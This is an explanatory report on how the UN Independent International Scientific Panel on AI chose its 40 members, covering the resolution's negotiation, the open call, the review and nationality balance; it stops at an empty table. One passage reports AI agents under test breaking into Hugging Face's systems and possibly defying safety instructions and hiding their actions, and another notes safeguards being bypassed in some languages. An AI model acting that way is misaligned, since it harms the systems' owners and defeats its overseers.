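# How the 40 members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were chosen

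## What is the UN scientific panel on AI?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a group of 40 experts who review research on artificial intelligence (AI) for the member states of the United Nations (UN). More than 2,600 people applied to join it. On 4 February 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, submitted 40 names to the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February, for a term that ends on 11 February 2029.

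Some reports date the list a day later. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, dated its report 5 February, but Guterres spoke in New York in the afternoon, when it was already the next day in Beijing.

### Origins and timeline

In *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, an article for the UN's news service, Conor Lennon traces the idea of a panel to 2023, when Guterres convened technologists and academics after the release of ChatGPT and asked them how the world might govern AI safely. This group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The Advisory Body was temporary and gave policy advice to the Secretary-General, whereas the General Assembly created the Panel to do scientific work.

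Governments took up both proposals in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that is part of the Pact for the Future. They then negotiated the details, and the Assembly adopted the result eleven months later as resolution 79/325.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact and with it decides to create a scientific panel on AI |
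| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which establishes the Panel and sets the rules for choosing its members |
| 25 September 2025 | The open call, a public invitation to apply, begins |
| 31 October 2025 | The open call closes, after more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries |
| 4 February 2026 | Guterres submits the list of 40 names |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the 40 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions |

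The General Assembly received the list of names just under fourteen weeks after the open call closed, and voted eight days later.

### What the Panel does

The UN General Assembly established the Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Panel's main task is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members do this by "synthesizing and analysing existing research"; their task does not include running their own experiments. They may also issue thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on a single subject, whenever they think one is necessary.

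The yearly report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report, for instance, how reliably a certain kind of test finds dangerous behaviour in an AI system. A government could use that finding to write a law, but the Panel could not tell it to do so. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel, it has no regulatory role and will not enforce standards. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, according to *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, a notice from UNIN, the UN's network for innovation staff.

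The opening paragraph of the Assembly's resolution limits the Panel to "the non-military domain." But when an Al Jazeera Arabic reporter asked Guterres on 4 February about the use of AI in Gaza, he replied that the weaponization of AI was a major concern and that he hoped the Panel would help clarify what was happening (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). That answer is hard to reconcile with the resolution. The Panel's own press material from September 2026 keeps to the non-military limit.

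The Panel largely manages its own internal affairs. Its members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members first met in person in Madrid in April. The co-chairs must also update the General Assembly on their work and hear governments' views up to twice a year. The Assembly held an informal briefing on the Panel on 19 June 2026, less than two weeks before the Panel's first report came out.

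Members serve three-year terms. The UN calls the Panel a standing mechanism, but the Assembly reserved the right to decide, during a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. Governments could therefore change the Panel's mandate while the first 40 members are still serving. The resolution has no rules on whether members may serve again or how to replace a member who resigns.

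### The UN bodies involved

Five parts of the UN helped choose the members, and the General Assembly made the final decision. All 193 member states sit in the Assembly, each with one vote. Most of its resolutions do not bind governments, but it can create UN bodies and appoint people to them. The Assembly formally established the Panel, so governments wrote the rules under which Guterres had to pick his names. AP (2026), reporting on the vote, described Guterres as the man who established the Panel.

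The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, the Secretariat. For this panel, Secretary-General Guterres ran the open call and recommended 40 people, but he could not appoint anyone. He leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so the members he recommended will serve more than two of their three years under his successor.

Before Guterres settled on his list, three organisations reviewed the applications:

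- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), in Geneva, is the UN agency for telecommunications. It works on technical standards, including standards for AI, and runs a yearly summit called AI for Good.
- UNESCO, the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, has its seat in Paris. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.
- The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is much younger. According to UN ODET's *Who we are*, the General Assembly established it on 1 January 2025; it advises the UN's leadership on technology and supports the carrying out of the Global Digital Compact. It took the place of an earlier office, that of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology.

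In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, Guterres called the work of ITU, UNESCO and ODET an "independent review". ITU and UNESCO are specialised agencies with their own member states and elected heads. ODET is part of the Secretariat and answers to the Secretary-General, so in its case "independent" cannot mean independent of Guterres.

The same three organisations now staff the Panel's secretariat, a small team that handles logistics, administration and any other support the members request. Amandeep Gill, Guterres's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates the secretariat. It does not direct the scientific work, and no part of the UN reviews or approves the Panel's findings.

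Funding is a weaker point, because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", that is, without a new budget. At the press conference on 4 February, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting pointed out that the UN expected to run out of cash in July, and asked how it could then pay for a panel. Guterres answered that he had no doubt funding could be found for a purpose of global interest. The resolution also invites governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, provided these are public.

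The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created in the same resolution, had no role in choosing the members but is the main audience for their work. It is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Panel presents its report there, and governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue reports that delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants attended the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments do not negotiate a text at the meeting, and its only formal outcome is a summary written by the two diplomats who chair it. The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

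### What it means to be a member

Members serve in their personal capacity, which means that they sit on the Panel as individual experts and not as representatives. Guterres described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution". This independence applies to their role on the Panel, and they may keep their jobs at universities or companies. Governments may also have nominated some of them, since the Assembly told Guterres to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states.

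The position is also unpaid, as the UN's *Open Call for Candidates* stated. Members therefore depend on other income during their three-year terms, and for many this will be a salary from a university, a company or a public body.

### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed and in time for the Dialogue in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the state of AI science to the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel also noted that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

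Two thematic briefs followed. The first, published on 21 September 2026, dealt with an incident from that summer. While the company OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. One is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, more serious reading is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, and can lead them to break safety instructions on purpose and hide what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

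The second brief, in November, was closer to the concerns of poorer countries. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the Panel's finding that a country can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, for example by adapting openly available ones to local needs. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel also warned in this brief that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around the safety protections more easily in some of them.

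These publications show why the panel's membership matters. A body that weighs existing research has to decide which studies count, how far one incident at one company supports a general conclusion about training, and whether the languages of small countries deserve their own brief. A panel of only machine learning researchers, or only people from rich countries, might well have decided differently. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies rest on a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be believed.

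Governments cannot edit or block the Panel's reports. They can comment when the co-chairs come before the Assembly, and they can reconsider the mandate in 2027. But they had their most direct influence on what the Panel writes when they set the rules for choosing its members and then voted on the names.

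## How did governments settle who would choose the members?

From January to August 2025, governments negotiated how to choose the members, and the method changed in almost every draft. They discussed a selection committee, then an election by the General Assembly, then an appointment committee half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General. In the end they asked the Secretary-General to pick 40 people, told him to consider governments' nominees, and left the appointment to the Assembly.

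When governments agreed to the Panel in the Global Digital Compact, they left the method of choosing its members to a separate negotiation. In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, asked ambassadors Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica to lead it, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UN calls diplomats in this role co-facilitators. They chair the meetings, collect the delegations' proposals and write each new draft, but the Assembly has to adopt the result.

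Governments did most of the work among themselves. According to the timeline on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, delegations went through the first full draft five times between 1 April and 12 May 2025, and through the next draft three times in late May. Companies, researchers and civil society groups had two meetings, on 18 February and 2 April. Each lasted a couple of hours, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025).

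| Text (2025) | Who could nominate | Who would select | Who would confirm | Members | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations | A selection committee would oversee the choice | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Expert Committee: states, stakeholders and AI expert networks. Advisory Committee: not specified | Secretary-General for the Expert Committee, General Assembly for the Advisory Committee | No separate step | 20 and 40 | Equal seats for each regional group on the Advisory Committee |
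| Revision 1, 15 May | No rule reported | Independent Appointment Committee | No separate step reported | 40 | None reported |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Open call, with consideration for nominations from states and others | Secretary-General | General Assembly | 40 | None |
| Revision 3, 24 June | As in revision 2 | Secretary-General | General Assembly | 40 | Two per nationality; no UN employees |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Open call, with no mention of state nominations | Secretary-General | General Assembly | 40 | Two per affiliation; no UN employees |
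| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Open call, with consideration for nominations from states | Secretary-General | General Assembly | 40 | Two per nationality and two per affiliation; no UN employees |

### What the governments disagreed about

The main dispute was over how much influence governments should have on a panel of scientists. Developing countries negotiated together as the Group of 77 and China. On 19 February the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Independent scientists would staff the working groups and write the science. Above them, states would elect a bureau to steer the work, and government representatives would sit in a plenary.

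Nine days later, in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators summed up the positions they had heard. They suggested choosing independent experts on scientific merit, through "an open nomination process overseen by a selection committee". They did not specify who would sit on this committee or how many members the Panel would have. On 14 March the Group of 77 replied that it "strongly rejects" such a committee. It argued that a committee would have nothing left to do, because states would elect the bureau and clear criteria would determine which scientists joined the working groups.

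Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group, and he describes the dispute from its side. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he writes that his bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance, and a greater part in nominating experts. He says the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". "Tenuous" understates what the Group had asked for in February and March, which was a plenary of governments and an elected bureau, but it may describe the Group's later position.

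The European Union's public position fits his account of the other side. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed that the bloc had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Both sides had a reasonable case. A government that had no part in setting up the Panel can more easily ignore findings it dislikes. But Oweke himself notes that the IPCC's approval procedures, in which governments take part, have grown harder as climate change has become more politicized.

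Iran took a harder line than the Group did in its statements. Its delegation said the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". According to Rahimi-Midani, other states quietly shared this view. He thinks such positions undermine the independence the Panel was meant to have.

Governments disagreed much less about technology companies. Oweke reports wide agreement that the Panel needed protection from the companies' influence, since industry pays for so much AI research. Yet none of the texts from June onwards barred company employees from membership; candidates only had to disclose their interests.

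### The zero draft: two committees and 60 people

Five days after the Group of 77 rejected a selection committee, the co-facilitators issued the zero draft, the first version written as a resolution. It dropped the selection committee and divided the Panel in two. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, after inviting nominations from states, other interested parties and networks of AI experts. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight seats for each of the five regional groups into which the UN sorts its member states for elections. All 60 people would serve in their personal capacity, normally for three years, with the possibility of a second term. The first members of the Expert Committee would serve only two years, so that the two committees' terms would not end together.

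Governments would have had a real election only for the Advisory Committee, the weaker of the two. The Expert Committee would oversee everything the Panel published, define the research areas and assign the members of both committees to working groups, while the Advisory Committee would "contribute".

Business groups preferred the smaller committee. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed a body of 20 as small and agile enough to keep up with the technology. It also asked how the Assembly would elect the other 40, because the draft had no procedure for nominating them. The CCIA (2025), an association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, wanted industry representatives on the Panel and clear safeguards against "undue political interference".

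Civil society groups also worried about politics. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (4 April 2025), they warned that the Advisory Committee's vague role could allow it to "mediate or neutralise" the substance of the Panel's work. They added that the experts would be unpaid, and that few good ones would accept this for a panel that was not truly independent.

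A group at Oxford tried to keep the governments and the experts apart. On 28 April, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested replacing the 40 elected individuals with a council of 40 elected states. The selection would then run as follows:

1. ODET, the UN's technology office, would set criteria and process the applications.
2. The Secretary-General would put together a slate of 15 to 20 experts.
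3. The council of states would approve the slate.

ODET would reject anyone who currently worked for a government or a company, or who earned significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could apply, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. Morse and colleagues thought this would give governments some influence over the choice of experts while protecting the experts' independence. But that protection was seriously incomplete, because the same council could rewrite passages of the Panel's yearly report by a two-thirds majority.

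The method that governments finally adopted, in which the Secretary-General draws up a list and states approve it, looks much like steps 2 and 3. It differs in that all 193 states approve the list, people who work for companies or governments may apply, and states cannot edit the reports. Nothing in the co-facilitators' letters suggests that they took the idea from Oxford.

### The Independent Appointment Committee

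On 15 May the co-facilitators dropped the two committees. Revision 1 proposed a single panel of 40 and a separate Independent Appointment Committee to choose its members. CADE, a civil society project that followed the negotiations, described the arrangement in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Member states would nominate candidates for the committee, a new body called the Plenary on AI would elect ten of them, and the Secretary-General would appoint another ten. These 20 people would appoint the 40 members of the Panel for three years.

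Under this design, governments would choose some of the committee members who would select the experts, but would not vote on the experts themselves. The Secretary-General would not have full control either, because his ten appointees made up only half of the committee. If the committee had decided by majority, a candidate would have needed votes from both halves.

The draft's Plenary on AI resembled the plenary of governments that the Group of 77 had wanted since February. It would belong to the General Assembly, meet twice a year and give the Panel input on its work. But the proposed appointment committee was close to the kind of body the Group had rejected in March. The committee had support outside the negotiations. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, counted it among the draft's important improvements.

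The committee stayed in the draft resolution for 20 days. Delegations discussed revision 1 on 20, 27 and 28 May, and on 4 June the co-facilitators issued revision 2, which dropped both the committee and the Plenary on AI. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records the change but gives no reason for it. In the letter accompanying the new draft, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said only that they had used edits proposed by member states and their own "bridging proposals" on points where states disagreed.

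Two explanations are possible, but both are guesses. The Group of 77 was known to object to selection committees. Governments that opposed any channel of political influence also had an obvious reason to oppose the Plenary on AI, and without the Plenary, no body was left to elect half of the committee. The second explanation is incomplete because the General Assembly could have elected those ten members itself.

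### The open call, and limits on who could be chosen

Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* contained the basic method that remained until the end of the negotiations. The co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General to launch an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He would give due consideration to nominations from member states "and other nominations". Voters normally have to accept or reject a closed list as a whole.

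This draft gave the Assembly a final vote on the members, which it would not have had under revision 1. But the Secretary-General gained more, because he would now choose all 40 names instead of half of the people who chose them. Global Partners Digital was therefore only half right to call the draft "a clear regression" towards a process run by states. It also reported that by mid-June the Group of 77 had told the other delegations it could not support the text, and that the group wanted stronger support for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies.

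The next draft, revision 3, which the United Nations published on 24 June, dealt mostly with who could not be on the list. The Secretary-General could recommend no more than two people of the same nationality and no UN employees. Candidates now had to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas revision 2 had only encouraged them to. The draft also dropped the word "closed". Oweke's account helps to explain the ban on UN staff. UN agencies compete for mandates and money in AI, and governments wanted to keep the Panel out of these contests.

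Because no more than two members can share a nationality, a panel of 40 must include at least 20 nationalities. Rahimi-Midani objects that the limit may exclude world-class researchers, especially those who hold two passports, and the resolution has no rule for counting dual nationals. The objection has some force because the field's best-known researchers work in a few countries. But without the limit, only the general requirement of geographical balance could have prevented a panel with ten Americans.

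Governments nearly went without a limit on members of the same nationality. Revision 4 of the United Nations text, dated 17 July, limited members by affiliation (the university, company or other organisation a person belongs to) and no longer by nationality. Forty people from one country could have met that limit if they came from 20 different employers. The co-facilitators had also replaced every mention of nominations by states with a line saying that the Secretary-General should take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, "including from developing countries". This looks like an attempted trade in which developing countries would get attention for their experts but no special role for their governments.

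The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called revision 4 the "final draft" in their letter of 17 July. They put it under a silence procedure, which meant that the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. But a copy of the UN's document list on the blog page *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) includes a fifth revision, dated 1 August, and the resolution that the Assembly adopted on 26 August differs from revision 4 on exactly these points. Presumably at least one delegation objected, but it is not public which.

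### "Due consideration to nominations from Member States"

The final text includes both limits, two members per nationality and two per affiliation. It also restores nominations by governments. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to make his choice "with due consideration to nominations from Member States". The final text does not restore the words "and other nominations", which had followed in the June drafts. Anyone could still apply through the open call, but governments are the only nominators that the resolution mentions.

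This wording gave each side part of what it wanted. Developing countries secured an official way to nominate candidates, and the governments that feared political influence avoided a plenary, an elected bureau and reserved seats for government nominees. "Due consideration" requires the Secretary-General only to consider the nominations. He could reject every government nominee and still comply, or choose only government nominees if the list met the other criteria. The resolution does not require him to publish the nominations or explain why he passed over a candidate, so outsiders cannot check how much weight a nomination carried.

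Neither side pressed the matter further, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. That shows only that no state insisted on a vote, although Rahimi-Midani writes that all 193 member states reached consensus. The Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned other governments not to mistake its flexibility for willingness to give up its core priorities. It listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among the points it had stressed during the talks.

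Oweke thinks that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the Panel and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". He is writing about the Panel's working methods, but his description also fits the selection rules. The Assembly put the entire procedure into one sentence of about 100 words. It did not provide for a selection committee, although the co-facilitators had twice proposed one, or specify who should review the applications. Governments also did not agree on how to weigh a candidate's expertise against the balance of regions and sexes, or against a nomination from a government, and they left all of these decisions to Guterres.

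## How were more than 2,600 applications reduced to 40 names?

The UN says it first assessed every applicant's expertise, then chose the 40 names by also weighing discipline, region, gender and government nominations. It has published the criteria, the number of applications and the names of the three organisations that reviewed them. But in its public account, it does not explain how the reviewers scored applicants, how many reached a shortlist or how much a government's support counted.

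### The criteria

In paragraph 3 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly told Guterres to choose people with "outstanding expertise" in AI and "related fields" who could work across disciplines, and to balance the list by region and gender. In weaker terms, it told him to take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The only firm requirements were that the panel have 40 members, with at most two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees.

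Anyone can check most of these limits against the list, but the other criteria require judgement. The Assembly set no minimum number of publications, no quota for each region and no target share of women. It is unclear whether a list of 25 men and 15 women would have counted as balanced. Governments also did not define "related fields", so the UN had to define the term when it wrote the open call.

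### The open call

People had 37 days to apply, from 25 September 2025 until just before midnight in New York on 31 October. According to the UN's page for the call, applicants had to fill in an online form and email a CV of at most three pages, both in English. Anyone who did only one of these was ineligible. Panel work was unpaid, and applicants had to disclose their conflicts of interest.

The UN has six official languages, and accepting only one of them must have made the reviewers' work much easier. It was probably a small obstacle for computer scientists, who publish mostly in English anyway. A lawyer or public health specialist who works in French or Arabic may have found it a larger one, and the call was looking for such people too. It listed fields under three headings:

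- **Artificial intelligence:** machine learning, language, vision, robotics, safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and the links between AI and neuroscience.
- **Applied AI:** uses in health, climate science, agriculture, engineering and transport, and problems of digital society such as disinformation.
- **Related fields:** the effects of AI on society, the economy and the environment, along with ethics, rights, international law and public policy.

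The UN's *FAQ* now groups the members' backgrounds under headings similar to the call's: core technical expertise, applied work, and policy, ethics and impact. The reviewers may therefore have used the call's headings to balance the disciplines, although the UN does not say so.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for 40 places, so about 1 in 65 succeeded. No more than two members could share a nationality, so applicants from any country with more than 130 candidates had worse odds than that, however strong they were. A strong applicant from a country with five candidates had a much better chance. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 37 countries for the 40 members, so more than 100 of the countries with applicants have nobody on the Panel.

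The *FAQ* does not break down the applications by country, gender or field. Women hold 19 of the 40 places, for example, but without knowing how many women applied, nobody outside the UN can work out whether they were more or less likely than men to be chosen.

### Expertise first, balance second

The resolution lists expertise and balance in the same sentence without putting either first, but the UN's *FAQ* puts expertise first. It says that all candidates were assessed on "merit-based criteria of outstanding expertise", "whereafter" the 40 members were identified. At this second step, expertise counted again, along with an interdisciplinary perspective, the balance of regions and sexes, the inclusion of candidates from developing countries and nominations by governments. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, gave journalists a similar account on 4 February. As Lennon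 reported it, the UN chose the experts for their globally recognised expertise, and geography and gender "also came into play".

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose three people apply for two places, and reviewers score their expertise out of 100. Applicants A and B, who come from the same region, get 95 and 90. Applicant C, who comes from another region, gets 70.

| Method | Who gets the two places | Why |
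|---|---|---|
| Balance first, one place per region | A and C | C is the only applicant from the second region and would get in with a score of 30 |
| Expertise first, pass mark 80 | A and B | C drops out before anyone considers regions |
| Expertise first, pass mark 60 | A and C | All three pass, and regional balance then favours C over B |

Putting expertise first thus guarantees a minimum standard, so nobody can get in on nationality or gender alone. But it does not guarantee that the best-qualified people get the places, and how much it changes the result depends on the pass mark. If the UN set a very high one, few applicants were left and there was little room for balance. If 400 of the 2,600 passed, the second step rejected nine in ten of them and largely determined who got a place. The *FAQ* does not say whether there was a pass mark.

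Scoring everyone on a single scale would also have been hard. Citations are a rough measure of a machine learning researcher's standing, but a poor one for a journalist or an expert on children's rights. The reviewers could sensibly have used separate standards for separate fields. If they did, they began balancing the disciplines while assessing expertise, and the two steps were less distinct than the UN's account suggests.

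The European Commission is more exact than the UN about how it chose its own panel of AI experts. It allowed at most three nationals of any one country, and it preferred the underrepresented gender "when candidates were equally qualified", so gender could only break a tie. In the UN's selection, gender may also have only broken ties, or it may have counted for much more.

### The review and the Secretary-General's choice

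The open call did not name the people or organisations that would read the applications. When Guterres presented the list on 4 February 2026, he thanked ITU, ODET and UNESCO for their "vital support" but did not mention a review. Eight days later, on the day of the appointment, he said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates "after independent review" by the three bodies.

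Their involvement was publicly known, however. While the call was still open, Portugal's public science funding agency, FCT, described the panel as "of ITU, ODET, and UNESCO" in its *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). FCT was wrong about whose panel it was, but it evidently knew which organisations were handling the applications.

The three reviewing bodies had 96 days between the application deadline and the submission of the list, including the end-of-year holidays. At three pages each, the curricula vitae alone could have come to 7,800 pages. If a reader spent 20 minutes on each application, reading them all once would have taken nearly 870 hours, or about 22 working weeks for one person. A small team could manage that. The UN has not explained how the three bodies divided the work, so an application may have had only one reader or as many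 as three, one from each body.

There was probably a shortlist. The open call said that the UN would directly contact "candidates under consideration", which suggests a group smaller than the pool of more than 2,600 applications but larger than the final 40. The UN's public pages do not give the group's size or any names, and they do not mention interviews.

It is also unclear whether Guterres or UN officials effectively made the final choice. The resolution made it Guterres's responsibility, and he told reporters that he had proposed the list. But the three bodies may have given him 40 names that he then approved, or they may have sent him several hundred qualified people and left him and his advisers to balance the Panel. Either would fit the statement that the selection came "after" a review.

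The Secretary-General submitted the list to the Assembly in a formal note. The UN's entry for the meeting of 12 February, the United Nations' *Assemblée générale* (2026), identifies the note as document A/80/619. *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*, by the digital policy news service Digital Watch, summarises the submission and gives the usual account of the method, an open global call that drew more than 2,600 applications.

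### Did it help to have a government's support?

The open call repeated the rule that Guterres had to consider governments' nominations, but it gave governments no separate way to submit a name. Every candidate had to complete the form and send a curriculum vitae, and the *FAQ* confirms that all 40 members were applicants, so a nomination could support an application but not replace it. By contrast, states could nominate experts for the UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war by diplomatic note, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (UNODA, 2025).

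Governments backed at least two of the members. Mexico's science ministry, Secihti (2026), announced that the Mexican government had promoted the candidacy of Carlos Coello Coello, a computer scientist. When the Assembly voted, Ukraine's representative objected to the expert "nominated by the Russian Federation", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). That expert was Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance at Sberbank.

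These two cases show that a government's backing did not rule a candidate out, but they do not show that it helped, because governments tend to announce the candidates who win and have little reason to mention those who lose. Secihti's announcement is dated 21 February, nine days after the appointment. To measure the effect of a nomination, one would need to compare the share of nominees who got a place with the 1.5 per cent for all applicants. Even a large difference would not prove favouritism, because governments may well have nominated their strongest scientists.

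Endorsements from outside government had no formal standing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a policy group in Washington, publicly supported five candidates, none of whom is on the Panel. This is weak evidence that the UN ignored such support, because five candidates with the average 1 in 65 chance would all have missed out about 93 per cent of the time. Even with a 1 in 10 chance each, all five would have missed out more often than not.

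### Was the selection "non-transparent"?

The sharpest criticism of the process came from the United States. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission to the UN, told the Assembly on 12 February that the Trump administration was concerned about "the non-transparent way" the Panel was chosen. The AP report in Newsday (2026) that quotes her does not specify which part of the process she meant. The UN's summary of the meeting covers her other objections but omits this one. It also quotes Mexico's representative, whose country's candidate had just been appointed, praising the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind the selection.

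The UN does not seem to have answered her directly. Guterres's statement of the same day comes closest to a reply, giving the number of candidates and the three reviewing bodies. The later *FAQ* adds the order of the two steps. The table shows what the UN made public at each stage and what is missing from the open call, the *FAQ* and Guterres's statements.

| Stage | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
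| Criteria | The full text, before applications opened | The weight of each criterion |
| Applications | The total, the number of countries, the questions on the form | A breakdown by country, gender or field |
| Review | The three organisations, and that expertise came first | The reviewers' names, the scoring rules, the number of readers per application |
| Shortlist | Only that the UN would contact candidates under consideration | Its size and the names on it |
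| Government nominations | That Guterres had to consider them | Their number, the nominees, the weight they carried |
| Final choice | The 40 names | Reasons for choosing them, and any changes Guterres made to the reviewers' proposals |

Lovelace's charge is wrong about the beginning and end of the process. Anyone could read the criteria, anyone except UN staff could apply, and the Assembly had the names for eight days before it voted. But she had a point about the stages in between. Every delegation would have noticed if Guterres had recommended three Brazilians, but nobody outside the UN could have found out if a reviewer had chosen a former colleague over a better candidate.

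Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Well-known researchers might not apply if the UN published the names of everyone it turned down, and anonymous reviewers can be more candid. But the UN could publish the scoring rules and the number of government nominations without identifying any applicant.

Governments share the blame, because their own rules did not require Guterres to publish any of this. The United States could have asked for a vote on those rules in August 2025 but did not, and the process it complained about six months later had followed the resolution as written. Governments and applicants have to trust the UN's account of how more than 2,500 people were eliminated, though the lack of transparency is not evidence that the UN chose badly or unfairly.

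### Reviewers who also staff the secretariat

The three organisations that reviewed the applications now also staff the Panel's secretariat. Guterres announced this second role on 4 February, before the Assembly had appointed any Panel members. His description of their work as an "independent review" therefore needs some qualification.

The description is probably fair if he meant that no government took part, since UN officials, not diplomats, did the reviewing. But the reviewers still had a stake in the outcome, even apart from ODET's place in his own Secretariat. Their organisations were going to work with the successful applicants for three years. All three also have their own AI programmes, such as ITU's technical standards and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and the Panel's reports could strengthen these or make them look bad. A reviewer acting in good faith might still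 prefer applicants who seem easy to work with or who already think well of the organisation's projects.

There is no public evidence that UNESCO's reviewers looked for people who would promote its Recommendation, and there is a little evidence against it. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), a paper by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, criticised the Panel for dwelling on the weaknesses of AI governance instead of building on existing rules, including UNESCO's Recommendation. This suggests that the Panel had done little to promote the Recommendation by July, but the evidence comes from a single report, which the members wrote in less than five months.

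The same researchers do object to the secretariat's position within ODET, "a body with its own policy mandate", and want a firewall between the secretariat and the Panel's scientific work. They are not hostile to the Panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the advisory body that first proposed it. Their argument is about what happens after the appointment, but it also applies to the selection, where a firewall would come too late for the first 40 members.

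Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, told the Assembly in June that the Panel was independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*. He has a good case about the Panel's reports, which do not need UN approval, but the claim cannot hold for the choice of members, because UN officials sifted the applicants and the head of the UN recommended the list.

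With no appointment committee and no new budget, Guterres had few alternatives. ITU, ODET and UNESCO already had staff who knew the field. He could have reduced the conflict cheaply by having one group of officials review the applications and another staff the secretariat. Perhaps he did, but the *FAQ* does not say whether any of the reviewers now work for the Panel.

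## Which countries do the members come from?

The 40 members have 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. All five UN regional groups have members on the Panel, but the Western group's share of the seats is two and a half times its share of UN member states. The group is even more overrepresented when members are counted by where they work instead of by nationality.

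The United Nations gives one nationality for each member:

| Regional group | Members |
|---|---|
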